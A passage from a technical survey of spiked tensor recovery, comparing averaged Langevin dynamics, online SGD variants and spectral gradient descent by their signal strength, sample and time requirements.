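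Ding, Lin and Fang compare their result with a lower bound by Dudeja and Hsu, under which the product of memory, the number of passes over the data and λ²M must be at least of order n^k. Their method makes one pass and stores on the order of n² numbers, so for unrelated vectors no one-pass method with the same memory could improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. Tensor unfolding and similar spectral methods need fewer samples, but their memory use grows at least like n^(k/2).

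### Averaging a hot run

Das and Schramm keep the single vector and the single noisy tensor, and use Langevin dynamics to average the gradient. With the tensor scale λ = S/√n, the signal part of the gradient at one random point is only about λn^(−(k−1)/2) times as large as the noise part. For odd k, the signal part points towards v at every point on the sphere, while the noise parts at two random points are almost uncorrelated. Averaging the gradient over the whole sphere therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio to λn^(−(k−1)/4).

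For k = 3, n = 10,000 and λ = 10, averaging raises the ratio from 0.001 to 0.1. The averaged gradient, which for k = 3 is again proportional to a partial trace, then has an overlap of about 0.1 with the spike. In general, the overlap at λ = n^((k−2)/4) is n^(−1/4), which is just large enough for the signal to outweigh the random motion.

For odd k, the hot run has an inverse temperature of about 1/(λn^((k−1)/2)), so the estimate moves almost at random. The data bias this motion slightly, so the average of the positions visited points along the averaged gradient, which the algorithm never computes directly. The algorithm rescales the average position to the sphere and starts the second run from there, at a constant temperature.

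The second run reaches the spike in a time that does not grow with n. This was hard to prove because the run's starting point depends on the same noise that drives the run. Das and Schramm show that, apart from approximation error, the starting point depends only on the part of the noise that is linear in x. The rest of the noise is independent of the starting point, which is therefore unlikely to lie in a trap.

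For even k, the gradients at x and −x cancel, so the second run starts instead from the leading eigenvector of the matrix of averaged coordinate products. This eigenvector is a warm start once λ exceeds a large enough multiple of n^((k−2)/4).

Both versions succeed once S is of order n^(k/4), with a probability that tends to one very quickly. However, the guarantee requires an averaging time of about n^(2k−2) for odd k and n^(2k) for even k, in units comparable to the time the random motion takes to become nearly independent of an earlier position. For k = 3 and n = 10,000, that is 10¹⁶ units. Shorter averaging may well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover it.

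### Fewer samples or fewer steps

An online method that needs fewer samples also takes fewer steps, but this isn't necessarily true of a method that reuses a dataset. The table compares the guarantees for even k, omitting constants and logarithms. The third column uses λ = 1 per sample, k = 6 and n = 10,000.

| Method | Order of S | Samples | Steps or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain online SGD | n^((k−1)/2) | 10²⁰ | One step per sample |
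| Matrix started at the identity | n^(k/4) | 10¹² | One step per sample, with n² parameters |
| Paired matrices, unrelated vectors | n^((k−2)/2) | 10¹⁶ | One step per sample, with order n² parameters |
| Averaged Langevin dynamics | n^(k/4) | 10¹² | n^(2k) units of time, or 10⁴⁸ |

Averaged Langevin dynamics needs far less signal than plain gradient methods, but it replaces the plateau with an even longer averaging phase. Momentum and normalisation don't change the powers of n for a random start.

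The only known gain from spectral gradient descent is in the number of steps. The method treats the weights as a matrix and sets every singular value of the gradient to 1, which keeps the gradient's directions but discards their relative sizes. It is an idealised form of Muon, an optimiser for training neural networks. Braun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment*, analyse it for phase retrieval with a network of n hidden units. The inputs have variance 1 + ω in one direction perpendicular to the signal v, and variance 1 in the remaining directions.

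When gradient flow starts from small weights, the weight on the signal initially grows at rate 24 and the weight on the useless high-variance direction at rate 8(1 + ω). With ω = 100 the second rate is 808, so the network at first aligns with the wrong direction. The high variance also limits ordinary gradient descent to step sizes below about 1/(16(1 + ω)). Under spectral gradient descent, the square roots of all the weights grow by the same amount per step. The weight on the useless direction stops growing after a number of steps that does not depend on n, while the weight on the signal keeps growing.

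Braun, Bao and colleagues conclude that gradient descent takes longer than the spectral method in both stages. But at the step sizes in their theorems, the second stage takes on the order of √(n + ω) steps for the spectral method and at most about ω log n for gradient descent. These results clearly favour the spectral method only when ω is larger than about √n. In simulations with n = 300 and batches of 5,000 samples, the spectral method stayed aligned with the signal at large ω over a range of step sizes where gradient descent failed. The theorems use the exact population gradient, so they don't show how many samples either method needs.
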